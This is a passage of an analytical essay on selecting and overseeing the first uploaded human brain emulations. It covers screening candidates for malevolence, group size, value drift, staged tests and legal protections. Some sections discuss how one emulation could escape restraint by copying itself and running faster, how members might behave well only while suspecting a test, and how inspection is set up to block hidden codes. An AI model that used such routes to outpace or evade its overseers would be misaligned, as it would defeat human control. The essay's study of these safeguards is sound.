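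Emotional stability matters mainly for the candidate's own sake. She would wake up in a laboratory with a simulated body, knowing that her brain no longer exists and that other copies of her might be running. Someone prone to panic or depression would suffer more from this and behave less predictably. Every copy starts in the same state of mind, so if an employer copied a depressed woman a million times, a million people would start out depressed.

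A candidate's attitude to copying and deletion would decide how she felt about much of the work on offer. Shulman describes several reasons she might accept deletion. She might agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories and character, in which case the survival of a sibling copy may be enough. She might think that deletion is death but care about something more, like a soldier who would die for her country. Shulman supposes that such a soldier might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Or she might judge everything by its results and agree to make way for an emulation who would do more good. People who accept deletion for any of these reasons should feel less dread during a short life, provided they still hold these views when the time comes.

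### Where the criteria conflict

A sponsor could not simply score candidates on each quality and add up the marks.

| Quality | What it guards against | What an employer would want |
|---|---|---|
| Few malevolent traits | Cruel or tyrannical uploads | Some ruthlessness, in certain jobs |
| Philosophical competence | Permanent mistakes about values | No obvious demand for it |
| Emotional stability | Despair and erratic behaviour | As much as possible |
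| Acceptance of deletion | Dread among short-lived copies | As much as possible, for any reason |

Emotional stability is easy to confuse with psychopathy. A person who feels little guilt or fear may stay calm through tests that would distress almost anyone else. A sponsor who chose the calmest candidates could therefore choose psychopaths, so examiners would also need to check whether candidates are calm about other people's pain.

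If a candidate accepts deletion, her copies are protected from dread, but they are also useful to employers who would start and delete copies by the million. A person who cares little about the deaths of her own copies may care just as little about the deaths of other emulations, and she may one day be in charge of them. Refusing deletion under any circumstances makes a candidate's lineage safer if the law respects her refusal, but is terrible for her lineage if it doesn't. The best candidate is probably someone who would accept some short lives and refuse others, and can explain how she decides.

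Kindness can leave a person open to exploitation. Caplan, writing for Econlib, expected employers to choose docile people. Althaus and Baumann, discussing genetic selection, warn that too much trust invites exploitation, and that a regime could select against rebellion and independence by calling them "antisocial tendencies". Similarly, screening upload candidates for harmlessness might fill the first group with people who never say no, and their copies would be very easy to enslave.

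Wei Dai worried that choosing people for philosophical competence might provoke political opposition, partly because he thought atheists would be heavily overrepresented in the group. If religious people are also less willing to upload, they will be underrepresented among the candidates even before screening.

The survey also suggests that volunteers will lean towards utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their total effect on wellbeing. A sincere utilitarian might make an excellent candidate because she would count the suffering of every emulation, but she might also sacrifice a million of them for a larger benefit elsewhere. Other candidates might only pretend to be utilitarians. In the survey, Machiavellian people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several (again a correlation of 0.26), and Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that some may use utilitarian arguments to hide selfish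 aims.

The market would favor some desirable traits. Oesterheld's notes list intelligence, conscientiousness and a low tendency to anxiety among the traits that go with high productivity. Intelligent people also tend to be more patient, cooperative and law-abiding. Most emulations would probably have a mental age of 40 to 50 or more, when productivity peaks, and 50-year-olds support wars less than younger people do.

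Hanson predicts that emulations will be competitive workaholics, and that most of them may therefore be men. Althaus and Baumann report that Dark Tetrad traits are significantly more common in men. They add that psychopathy and narcissism can make someone more valuable to a company, because these traits may help with negotiating, motivating staff or winning public approval. Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does, and treats Hanson's predictions as weak evidence. Even so, a company that will earn money from the copies should not screen the originals.

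### Whether anyone can measure these traits

Most tests of malevolence are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever candidate can lie in both. Laakasuo and colleagues' survey asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Someone taking an anonymous survey loses nothing by being honest, but a candidate who wants to be among the first people uploaded can see which answers the examiners hope to hear. The questionnaire has problems even when people answer truthfully. The team had to drop some statements, including "I have never gotten into trouble with the law", because they fitted poorly with the rest, and they admit they used this short version to save resources.

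Interviewers can misjudge people even when they have strong reasons to study them closely. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. According to Althaus and Baumann, Churchill later said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler and added, "But I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin." Truman also thought that Stalin would keep his agreements. Some of these remarks may have been diplomacy, and politicians who need an ally are biased judges. A company that has found a brilliant candidate, or a government that has found a loyal one, will also be biased.

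Screening most needs to catch malevolent people with good self-control, and psychologists know least about them. Much of the research on psychopathy uses prisoners, whereas these people may never break the law and have no reason to see a therapist. The standard checklist for psychopathy, developed by Robert Hare and colleagues, has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, quick anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that the most dangerous people score high on the first group and low on the second, which gives them a lower total than a violent criminal who scores high on both.

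Asking other people about the candidate should work better than asking the candidate. Examiners could interview former colleagues, friends and partners, though a charming candidate may have fooled them and a ruthless one could bribe or threaten them. Governments go further for top-secret security clearances. Investigators talk to spouses and ex-spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a polygraph. Althaus and Baumann point out that people would find this intolerable for an ordinary job but accept it when the stakes are high enough. Clearance investigations are probably the best model available for screening uploads, because they cover years when the candidate had no idea anyone would check. But they are designed to find people who might betray secrets, so they may miss a careful sadist who keeps secrets well.

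Some psychologists have tried tests in which people perform tasks without knowing which trait the examiner is measuring. Althaus and Baumann looked briefly at this research and found that the few existing tests seem to have low validity, meaning they measure the intended traits poorly.

Brain imaging might eventually be harder to fool. An examiner could show a candidate pictures of people or animals in pain and look for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. An MRI machine costs between $300,000 and $3 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the first upload. But researchers would need examples of malevolent brains to calibrate the test, and the easiest to find are those of diagnosed psychopaths, who are the wrong sample. Judging people by their brains instead of their actions also raises ethical problems. The scan for uploading will record far more than an MRI machine can, but nobody knows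 how to identify cruelty from a map of the brain's connections, and the scan will already have destroyed the candidate's brain.

The other criteria are also hard to assess. Academic reputation is a poor guide to philosophical competence. Sartre and Heidegger are among the famous intellectuals Althaus and Baumann list as having praised Mussolini, Hitler, Stalin or Castro. Examiners might learn more by giving candidates strong arguments against their own views and seeing how they respond, though a clever debater could fake an open mind.

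Examiners can assess a candidate's emotional stability by finding out how they coped with bereavement, illness, long isolation or public failure. Few people can hide all of that from everyone who knows them. But no candidate has ever woken up as a copy, so even a very steady record is only indirect evidence of how they would cope with it.

A candidate's attitude to being deleted is almost impossible to test before uploading. She can give a thoughtful and honest answer and still be wrong about how she will feel with ten minutes left to live. Examiners could learn more by testing a running emulation, but that test might be cruel, and it would come too late to help decide whose brain to scan.

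### How much an imperfect test would help

Even a quite unreliable test can be worth using. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, that 1 per cent of them are malevolent, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of everyone else. A sponsor then picks 20 people at random from those who pass. These figures are illustrative. If a fraction *p* of the pool is malevolent, the chance of choosing at least one malevolent person is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a pool in which self-selection has raised the malevolent share to 5 per cent.

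| | 1% malevolent | 5% malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent applicants | 100 | 500 |
| Malevolent applicants who pass | 20 | 100 |
| Other applicants who pass | 8,910 | 8,550 |
| Malevolent share of those who pass | 0.22% | 1.16% |
| Chance of at least one in 20, without the test | 18% | 64% |
| Chance of at least one in 20, with the test | 4% | 21% |

In the first pool, testing reduces the danger from nearly one in five to less than one in twenty. In the second, the danger after testing is still slightly higher than the first pool's was before testing. The survey on uploading does not support a share as high as 5 per cent. Its correlation might imply 2 or 3 per cent, in which case the chance after testing would be about 9 or 13 per cent.

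The catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose that 80 of the 100 malevolent applicants in the first pool are impulsive and 20 are careful and patient. A test that catches all the impulsive ones but none of the careful ones has a catch rate of 80 per cent. The chance of admitting a malevolent person is still only 4 per cent, but any malevolent person admitted will be the type that Althaus and Baumann fear most.

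A second test helps only if it catches malevolent people the first one missed. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of admitting at least one malevolent person from the first pool falls to about 1 per cent. But both tests may miss the same person, since someone who can charm an interviewer may also have charmed colleagues. If the second test catches only four of the 20 malevolent people who passed the first, the chance is still about 4 per cent. Examiners should therefore combine methods that fail in different ways, such as interviews and a search of court and employment records.

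A sponsor with thousands of applicants can also be stricter. With a higher pass mark, the test might catch 95 per cent of the malevolent applicants but wrongly reject half of the others. That would leave almost 5,000 people for 20 places, and the chance that the 20 included a malevolent person would be about 2 per cent. Nectome's list of about 25 people in 2018 would have been too short for such strict screening.

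A strict test can harm the people who fail it. Even with the original pass mark, the test rejects 1,070 people from the first pool, and 990 of them are not malevolent. A healthy applicant may not mind losing a place in an experiment very much, but a dying one might see it as a death sentence, and being labelled a psychopath could ruin anyone's life. Althaus and Baumann also fear that governments would use such tests to brand political opponents as psychopaths. Examiners should keep the results secret and reject people without giving them a diagnosis. A dying applicant who fails could still have her brain preserved, in case a better test later clears her.

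Among the candidates who pass, sponsors will favour those who are impressive, confident and good with the public, and a malevolent person who has just fooled the examiners may be all of these. If malevolent candidates who pass are three times as likely as anyone else to be picked, the chance of getting at least one from the first pool rises from 4 per cent under random selection to about 13 per cent. Drawing lots among everyone who meets the standard would avoid this increase.

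Recruitment may matter as much as testing. Althaus and Baumann note that rulers chosen by lot would be no more malevolent than the general population, which might be better than a contest that favours the ruthless. The same reasoning applies to candidates for uploading. Under the assumptions above, replacing the self-selected pool with an ordinary one cuts the danger from 64 to 18 per cent without any test, while testing the self-selected pool cuts it only to 21 per cent. A sponsor couldn't recruit a fully ordinary pool, because few healthy people picked at random would agree to have their brains destroyed. But it could ask doctors to approach patients who have already chosen aid in dying, instead of waiting for enthusiasts to apply. Most of those patients will never have wanted to live forever or rule anyone, though they would need an independent adviser to make sure they didn't mistake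 the experiment for a cure.

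## Choosing the group and checking its members after upload

After screening, a sponsor must decide how many of the acceptable candidates to upload. Copies of one trusted person would have little to quarrel about, but they would all share her faults. Five or ten different people could restrain one another. A hundred people from all over the world could claim to speak for humanity, but they would cost far more to scan and would probably include someone dangerous.

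### One lineage or several

A single lineage would cost less than a group of different people. The physicist Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that several emulations of one person need only one scan, and engineers have to make the software efficient only once. At the optimistic price for a scan, five copies of one person would cost $200–280 billion before hardware, and five different people would cost $1–1.4 trillion, unless later scans were cheaper than the first.

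Kent also asks whether many identical lives are worth as much as the same number of different ones. The question matters less for a first group, because copies with different jobs and friends soon stop being identical.

Shulman expected copies made from one saved state to share its motives, which would let them cooperate without courts or contracts. But people care especially about themselves, and *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, points out that copies of the same person could come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness.

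It would be worse if all the copies went wrong together. Suppose that each person has a 5 per cent chance of turning abusive after gaining power over other emulations. The figure is an assumption, and it covers decent people whom power corrupts as well as cruel ones who fooled the examiners. If the group consists of five copies of one person, and they all turn out the same way, the chance of an abusive majority is 5 per cent. If it consists of five different people whose chances are independent, at least three of them have to go bad. The probability of that is

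10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.1 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

| Group | At least one abusive member | Abusive majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one person | 5% | 5% |
| Five different people | 23% | 0.12% |
| Eleven different people | 43% | 0.0006% |
| 101 different people | 99.4% | practically zero |

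A varied group is much less likely to have an abusive majority but much more likely to have at least one abusive member, so variety is worth choosing only if the other members can stop that person.

### Whether the others could stop a bad member

In the discussion under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth relied on the decent members of a group of more than ten to keep any "evil sociopaths" in check. Everyday experience supports this. Most towns have some violent people and survive, because a violent person is about as strong as anyone else, has to sleep, and can't be in two places at once.

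An emulation might escape all of these limits. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that a single upload could turn into "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers" and that humanity would be unlikely to keep up. Other uploads would be unlikely to keep up either. If one member of a group of eleven starts copying herself and the number of copies doubles every hour, there are 16 of her after four hours, against ten other people. If she runs 100 times faster than they do, she has 100 days to prepare for each day they spend discussing how to respond.

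Hardware would limit her at first. By the earlier estimate, sixteen copies would need 72,000–144,000 of today's processors, and she could hardly take over that many unnoticed. Wyeth's argument is therefore strongest in the early years, when the data centre's owner can give every member one copy and the same speed. But then the owner provides much of the restraint, and the members can rely on one another only while someone keeps them equal.

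Mutual restraint also depends on temperament. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) recommend that the first upload be someone passive who dislikes conflict and values close relationships. They believe the first upload will inevitably become superintelligent, which is far from certain. If they are right, a single upload of this kind would be safer than an aggressive one. But a group of such people might not stand up to a bully, so a sponsor who relies on mutual restraint needs at least a few members willing to start an argument.

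### How shared circumstances undo the benefit

The figure of 0.1 per cent assumes that members turn abusive independently of one another, but real members would have a lot in common. The same company might scan them all, simulate their bodies with the same software, and cut them off from the same outside world. A fault in the emulation that dulled one member's sympathy would then dull everyone's. Members would also face the same temptations at the same time, and could talk one another into things that none of them would have done alone.

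*AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar problem with stored data. Keeping several copies of a file protects it against small random errors, but if they are all on one computer, a meteor that hit the computer would destroy them all.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the group's circumstances are bad. Each member then has a 32 per cent chance of turning abusive, compared with 2 per cent otherwise. Each member's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance of an abusive majority among five people rises from 0.12 to 1.9 per cent. Enlarging the group to eleven lowers that chance only to 1.0 per cent.

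Enlarging the group can make an abusive majority more likely. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of circumstances so bad that each member has a 60 per cent chance of turning abusive, and that each member's chance is otherwise about 2 per cent. A group of five then has a 3.4 per cent chance of an abusive majority, and a group of 101 has a 4.9 per cent chance. In the bad circumstances, enough members of a small group may happen to resist to keep the majority decent. In a large group, the proportion who turn abusive will be close to 60 per cent, so an abusive majority is almost certain.

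A sponsor should therefore vary the circumstances as well as the people. Two laboratories in different countries could use different scanning methods and different software, and some members could stay paused until the others have lived as emulations for a year. But every additional method needs its own tests on animals, and a new method is more likely than a proven one to produce a damaged person.

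### Who picks the group

If nobody else decides who is uploaded first, the developer will. It knows the most about the technology but is the worst placed to judge candidates fairly, and its founders may want to go first. Wyeth said he would fight to be uploaded, and described the goal as becoming one of the early emulations and shaping their culture, regulations and technology. He meant well, but a tyrant could state the same goal.

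Feygin and colleagues suggest excluding everyone involved in the research, and their families, from being uploaded. The Human Genome Project similarly barred staff of the participating laboratories from donating their DNA, partly because they might feel pressured to volunteer. Feygin and colleagues add that no team could stay objective while emulating a friend. The rule would also stop engineers from creating a position of power for an upload and then taking it themselves.

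A government could pay for the scans and enforce the rules, but it would be tempted to pick people for their loyalty. Copies of those people could form the loyal police force and army that Shulman feared. Other governments would have good reason to sabotage such a project or start their own.

Feygin and colleagues want people to choose the first upload together, "as a global community". But they advise against a popular election, since even an American president has to meet only a few requirements for age, residence and citizenship. They prefer the qualities people look for in a Supreme Court judge, including impartiality, empathy and wisdom, and add that the first upload should be a competent researcher. They don't say who would make the choice. The United Nations is an obvious candidate, but any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto a proposed Secretary-General,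 which favours people who have never offended a great power. Such a person might defend emulations poorly if a great power mistreated them.

A lottery is harder to rig through bribery and doesn't favour the ambitious, but people can refuse to take part. When Climate Assembly UK recruited members of the public to discuss climate policy in 2020, it wrote to 30,000 households and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers then chose about 110 of them to match the population in age, education, region and other respects. Far fewer people would volunteer for a procedure that destroys their brain, and matching those volunteers to the population in the same respects would not make their attitudes to death typical.

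The safest arrangement would split the decision. The developer would judge only whether it could scan a candidate, independent examiners would set the pass mark, and a public draw would choose among those who passed, with places reserved for different regions and religions. Several governments could inspect the draw. This would prevent anyone from filling the group with friends, but it would be slow, and rival governments might never agree to it.

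Candidates would also need time to change their minds. Feygin and colleagues note that NASA gave early astronauts about 570 hours of classes in their first year, and they suggest a training period for uploading too. Examiners would get to know the candidates, and anyone with doubts could leave before the scan. Healthy candidates could complete this training, but a dying one might have only a few weeks.

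### Whether the group would represent anyone

Wei Dai objected that people chosen for philosophical competence would not represent humanity because too many would be atheists. This objection seems justified. In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, about 73 per cent accepted or leaned towards atheism. Most people in the world belong to a religion, and they might reasonably object to a new kind of society founded mostly by people who reject religion.

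The criteria that Feygin and colleagues propose would skew the choice the same way. They favour candidates who value achievement, independence and new experiences, and who care less about tradition and power, because studies link the first three to greater satisfaction with life and traditional values to less. They also want candidates who care about the welfare of all people. It is sensible to want someone who may rule over others to care little about power and a lot about other people's welfare. But tradition has no obvious connection with cruelty, and a devout candidate would score lower for valuing it.

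A small group can't represent humanity even if a fair draw selects it. If 10 per cent of people hold some view, a random group of eleven has a 31 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. For a group of 101, the chance is about one in 40,000.

A representative group would be more legitimate and might be less likely to provoke a war, but it would not necessarily be kinder. Most people eat meat from factory farms, and many doubt that software could ever feel pain, so a representative group would share those attitudes. It also couldn't include a sample of later emulations, whom its decisions would affect most, because they don't exist yet.

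Sponsors could reject candidates for cruelty, which nearly every religion and culture condemns, and otherwise let the draw determine the members' values. Biological advisers who argue with the members in public could provide the group's philosophical competence. If Wyeth is right that a mistaken idea could become permanent, advisers would not be enough, since members can ignore them. But they could at least point out the mistake to everyone else.

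### Getting the first group to admit a second

Wei Dai asked why the first uploads would let anyone else in. Wyeth answered that if he were in the first batch, he would probably use the second to upload a lot of rationalists, the community to which he and most LessWrong readers belong. He also said he would not make himself sole ruler.

This answer shows how a group could stay narrow without anyone meaning harm. People trust those who think like them, so if each batch chooses the next, the third may resemble the first more than it resembles humanity.

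Members would also have selfish reasons to keep others out, since newcomers would compete for computers and weaken each member's influence. But if life as an emulation turned out to be miserable, they would be right to warn people against it. Someone outside the group should therefore decide whether a delay is justified, after hearing from the members.

A promise made before the scan is a weak safeguard, because the group could later agree among themselves to break it. Some arrangements would be harder to escape:

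- Before the first emulation wakes, the law sets a date for the second batch and says who will choose it, and the sponsor puts the money in a trust.
- Technicians scan the second batch early and store the data with custodians in several countries. At the earlier estimate of $300,000–600,000 a year per person, storage would cost very little compared with the scans.
- The group has a licence to run that lapses if outsiders find that it is blocking newcomers. The owner of the computers would then pause everyone, including any members who had wanted to let the others in.

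All of these depend on outsiders keeping control of the hardware. Shulman described another way to enforce agreements that might work even after emulations govern themselves. He imagined two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different person, setting up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Every inspector could see the same sensory feeds, and each would have a separate way to alert the world if somebody cheated. The team's messages would be short and public, which would leave little room for codes. The inspectors would also return to their saved states regularly, so that they couldn't carry military secrets home.

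A team like this could watch the first group for signs that it was preparing to shut others out. The team would need members from at least two lineages that distrust each other, which is another reason not to start with a single person. But rivals can still agree to exclude everyone else, as companies in a cartel do. The team should therefore include emulations from the batch waiting to get in, if custodians are willing to start a few of them early.

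### Whether power changes people

Wei Dai was scared of uploading carefully selected people, partly because "power corrupts". That saying is much older than the experiments that test it, and several of the best-known experiments have held up badly.

In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a basement at Stanford University. He planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become cruel. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that power can corrupt almost anyone. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that Zimbardo's team had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran another mock prison for the BBC in 2001 without that coaching. Their guards were uneasy about using their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. But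 some participants then began planning a harsher regime, and the researchers ended the study.

Other experiments tried to make people feel powerful for a few minutes. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just written about a time when they had power were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Ten years later Many Labs 3, a project that repeated published studies at about 20 universities, repeated one of their experiments and found no effect. In 2010, a study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed their hormones and made them take more risks. A replication with 200 people found neither effect, and the original study's first author, Dana Carney, has since said she doesn't believe the effects are real.

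Experiments with real money and real control over other people are more informative. In a 2015 paper, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less, and those with more followers and more options did so more often. People who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power eventually affected them too. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues got a more hopeful result. Power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, but less selfish if it mattered a lot.

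Careful screening may keep a group safe only for a while if Bendahan and colleagues are right, but it could do much more if DeCelles and colleagues are right. Both results need large replications, and neither team studied anything like the power an upload might have. Their participants held power briefly over people who could go home afterwards. A sponsor cannot learn from any experiment whether the 5 per cent assumed earlier should be 1 or 50 per cent, so relying on selection without checking the members later would be reckless.

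### Whether changed values are worse values

Members' values would also change for reasons unrelated to power. *AGI and Lock-in* lists hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments as causes of such changes in people. Engineers could protect an emulation from hunger and perhaps from ageing, but protecting it from new arguments and other people's opinions would require cutting it off from the world.

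Wyeth took comfort in people's tendency to endorse such changes, and said he felt protective of the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. The commenter who had raised the problem of drift guessed that about 70 per cent of this endorsement was tautological, since people value what they now value, and that another 20 per cent came from a habit of justifying past decisions. He thought only the remaining 10 per cent should count, because in those cases the earlier self would also have approved of the later one. When somebody answered that his own past self did approve of him, the commenter replied that a four-year-old would want the adult to spend far more on sweets and toys.

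The percentages are guesses, but the commenter is right about which question to ask. He also said that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years, and some evidence supports this. Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people for a 2013 paper and found that, at every age, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed. The older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed, but the gap suggests that a candidate can't promise much about her distant future self.

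An earlier self is not always the better judge, since a slaveholder who becomes an abolitionist might appall his younger self. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests more specific signs that someone's values have drifted instead of responding sensibly to new facts. One is that she now wants something that plainly contradicts values she once stated clearly. Another is that a less informed version of her, after hearing a fair summary of her reasoning, is sure that she has broken a rule she never wanted broken. A third is that her conclusions depend on the order in which she heard the arguments.

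Outsiders trying to prevent mass suffering need to know whether a member has become more willing to let other minds suffer. They don't have to decide whether her new views on art, religion or property are better than her old ones.

### Tests and returns to a saved state

Before a member took charge of other emulations, examiners could save her state, start several copies, and run Shulman's staged tests on them. One copy might be offered money to ignore an abusive employer. Another might be given control over a stranger's pain and told that nobody is watching. A human actor would have to play the stranger through a simulated body, because an emulation in that role would suffer.

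Running a test on an upload 300 times gives no more information than running it once if every run starts from the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers. Software does exactly the same thing each time under those conditions, a fact Kent's thought experiment relies on. Examiners would have to vary the situation, and they would still learn only about the kinds of temptation they had thought of.

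Testing members separately would also miss anything that happens only when they are together. To find out whether five decent people would talk one another into cruelty, examiners would have to copy all five and give the copies a convincing society to rule. As in Emma's case, members might behave well only because they suspected a test. Uncertainty about whether the tests were over might keep them honest, but they would have to live with it for years.

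Shulman's other check is to reset members to an earlier saved state before their values can drift. This suits short, repetitive work such as guarding a computer, but it works poorly for running a research project or a government, because each reset erases what the member has learned and the friendships she has made since that state was saved.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a compromise in which experienced minds keep working while fresher ones supervise them and step in to prevent a disaster. For an important decision, the institution starts several copies from the original state, gives each a different briefing, and lets them discuss it. It can then take a majority vote. Voting removes drift that is effectively random, but if all the briefings come from one biased official, the copies may all make the same mistake.

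Returning to a saved state can also preserve a mistake. A member who believed before her scan that emulations can't feel pain would believe it again after every return, even if many emulations had persuaded her otherwise in the meantime. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could even forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would bring philosophy to a halt. Every briefing should therefore include evidence about suffering, written by someone outside the group.

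### Limits on speed and self-modification

If a member runs at human speed, her old friends have time to notice whether she is becoming callous. If every member ran at that speed for the first few years, outsiders could follow what the group was doing and no member would have a head start. But this would rule out the fast alignment research that Wyeth hoped for. Sponsors could instead allow short fast runs on a fixed research problem and check each researcher between runs. At 100 times human speed, a one-day run would give a researcher a little over three months to change.

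Self-modification needs stricter limits. Members should not be able to change their own code, and any proposed change should need the consent of the other members and outside examiners. Most changes to a brain make it worse, so anyone who experiments on herself has to be willing to create damaged copies. The members keenest to try are therefore likely to be the least careful about suffering.

### What the tests cost the people tested

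Each test copy may be a person whom examiners create, deceive and then delete. Suppose a group has eleven members and examiners test each of them 100 times a year, with every test lasting one subjective day. That makes 1,100 copies a year, who together live for about three subjective years. If the members also return to a saved state every week, each of them loses a week of life and memories every time, which adds up to 572 lost weeks a year across the group.

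These numbers are tiny compared with what the tests might prevent. If the tests lower the chance that a million emulations will end up under an abusive regime by one in ten thousand, they spare 100 people on average. But the copies don't benefit from this, and Bradley and Saad's objections to treating an emulation this way fully apply to them. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequently returning human minds to earlier states, or testing them in some ways, would raise severe ethical problems, and uploaded people have human minds.

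Examiners learn nothing from repeating exactly the same day, so nearly all of their copies would live through different days. Even if an exact repeat of an unpleasant day adds no further harm, as one might argue in response to Kent's question about identical lives, this would reduce the total harm very little.

Examiners could reduce this harm in several ways. They could watch how members behave in their ordinary work, which requires no copies. They could also test the member herself, tell her the truth afterwards and let her carry on, as psychologists do with volunteers. Nobody would have to be deleted, but she would then know what a test looks like, which would make the next one less reliable. If a test requires a copy, examiners could store the copy afterwards and let it resume its life later, provided somebody has set aside the hardware.

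An independent board should approve each staged test as an experiment on a human being and limit the number of copies. Using copies is most justified just before a member takes charge of other emulations, when a mistake could hurt the most people. If a copy's behavior shows that the member is cruel, the sponsor can keep her from power, but it must still house and protect her and any copies it has stored.

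## Legal status and protection from cruelty

A sponsor can break its promise to house and protect an emulation unless somebody has the legal power to enforce it. Under present law, an emulation would be treated as a file on the sponsor's computer. Before anyone runs the first emulation, legislators would have to decide its legal status, who controls its scan and saved states, and how it can refuse, complain or leave.

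In a 2014 paper, Sandberg warned that emulated people could be not only deleted or edited but also copied without a trace, and that they would depend on hardware they don't control. He proposed strict privacy protection for them and "legal protection or ownership of the hardware", because the hardware is in a sense their body. In a 2013 talk covered by io9, he also raised the question of "time-rate rights", or whether an emulation may insist on running at human speed so that it can take part in ordinary society.

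The io9 article adds its writer's own 2010 list of rights. Nobody could shut down, edit or experiment on an emulation against its will. An emulation could also read its own source code, keep its thoughts private, and choose whether to copy itself. The list leaves out a right to be shut down on request, which an emulation in pain might want more than any of the others.

### Person, research subject or property

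If an emulation were legally the same person as the woman it was copied from, it would keep her house, marriage, debts and criminal record. Many volunteers would want this, but it conflicts with the law on death. American law generally counts a person as dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, so her heirs would own the house before the emulation started running. The idea also fails as soon as two copies exist, because both would have the same claim to her property and marriage.

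Legally treating the emulation as a new adult avoids both problems, and judges would not have to decide whether people survive uploading. The original could leave it money in her will, as she could to a child. But if she left nothing, it would start life with no savings and need hardware that costs $120–240 million a year to rent, on the earlier estimate, so it would depend on its sponsor from the start.

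The law could instead treat an emulation as a protected research subject, with a right to decent care and a right to withdraw. This would suit the first months, when nobody knows whether the emulation is healthy. It would be a poor permanent status, because the emulation would lose these rights once it was no longer part of the research, for example if it left the laboratory to work as a lawyer.

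If legislators do nothing, emulations will be property. They could still have some legal protection, since animals are property and many countries punish cruelty to them. But an owner can still sell an animal, or have it put down when it becomes expensive to keep.

The safest default is to treat an emulation as a new legal person from the moment it first runs, and to give it the added protections of a research subject until independent doctors judge it healthy.

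### Who owns the scan

An unrun brain scan is only data, but anyone with enough hardware could use it to create a person. American courts have given patients little control over tissue removed from their bodies. In 1990, the Supreme Court of California held that John Moore did not own the cells that his doctors had taken from him and turned into a valuable cell line, although he could sue them for hiding their plans. A company that scanned a donated brain would probably cite cases like this to claim ownership of the scan.

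A better rule would let companies hold scans only as custodians, following the original person's written instructions, and would make it a crime to run a scan without a licence. Once an emulation is awake, it should control the scan and its own saved states, because whoever holds them can start more copies of it. If several emulations come from the same scan, none of them should be able to consent for the others.

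### What an operator may do

The more permanent the act, the less say an operator should have.

| Act | Can anyone undo it? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Yes, by resuming | The emulation may pause itself. The operator may do so in an emergency, but must report it and resume by a set date |
| Edit | Only by returning to an earlier saved state | The emulation consents first and outsiders review the change |
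| Restart from a saved state | No, unless someone saved the later state too | The emulation consents first |
| Delete | Not if no saved state remains | Only the emulation may ask for it |

An emulation has to consent to an edit beforehand, because an operator could edit it to be glad about the change. A writer at io9 wanted emulations to have the right to read their own source code. That right is compatible with limits on self-modification as long as it doesn't include rewriting the code.

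### Company, complaints and a way out

The operator also chooses an emulation's surroundings, and io9 suggests that today's virtual worlds might be too boring to live in. Isolation would be worse than boredom. The United Nations' non-binding minimum rules for prisoners prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days. That would be a reasonable minimum protection for emulations too, if the law measured the days in subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, 15 subjective days pass in about 22 minutes, so an operator could break the rule by leaving an emulation alone for half an hour. An emulation running that fast also can't hold a conversation with a human, which is a good argument for Sandberg's time-rate right.

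An operator who controls every message an emulation sends can suppress its complaints. An independent advocate should therefore meet each emulation in private at fixed intervals, and the operator should have to explain any missed meeting.

To leave, an emulation needs another computer to run on and an operator willing to send it there. The law could set a deadline for the transfer and require the old operator to delete its copies afterwards. An emulation of 1,300–2,600 terabytes would take about 29 to 58 hours to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, so an operator could not plausibly claim that moving one is impossible.

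### Chomanski's case for competing protectors

The people who enforce these rules may be lazy, ignorant or corrupt. Chomanski (2022) therefore argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions well than on the ethics of the emulations' creators.

Chomanski takes his definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One being is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees. An emulation becomes less vulnerable if more suppliers can provide what it needs, if it needs the thing less, or if rules limit a supplier's freedom to refuse. Emulations would never have agreed to be vulnerable, and he compares them to very small children, except that they would have adult minds and might stay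 at someone's mercy for their whole existence.

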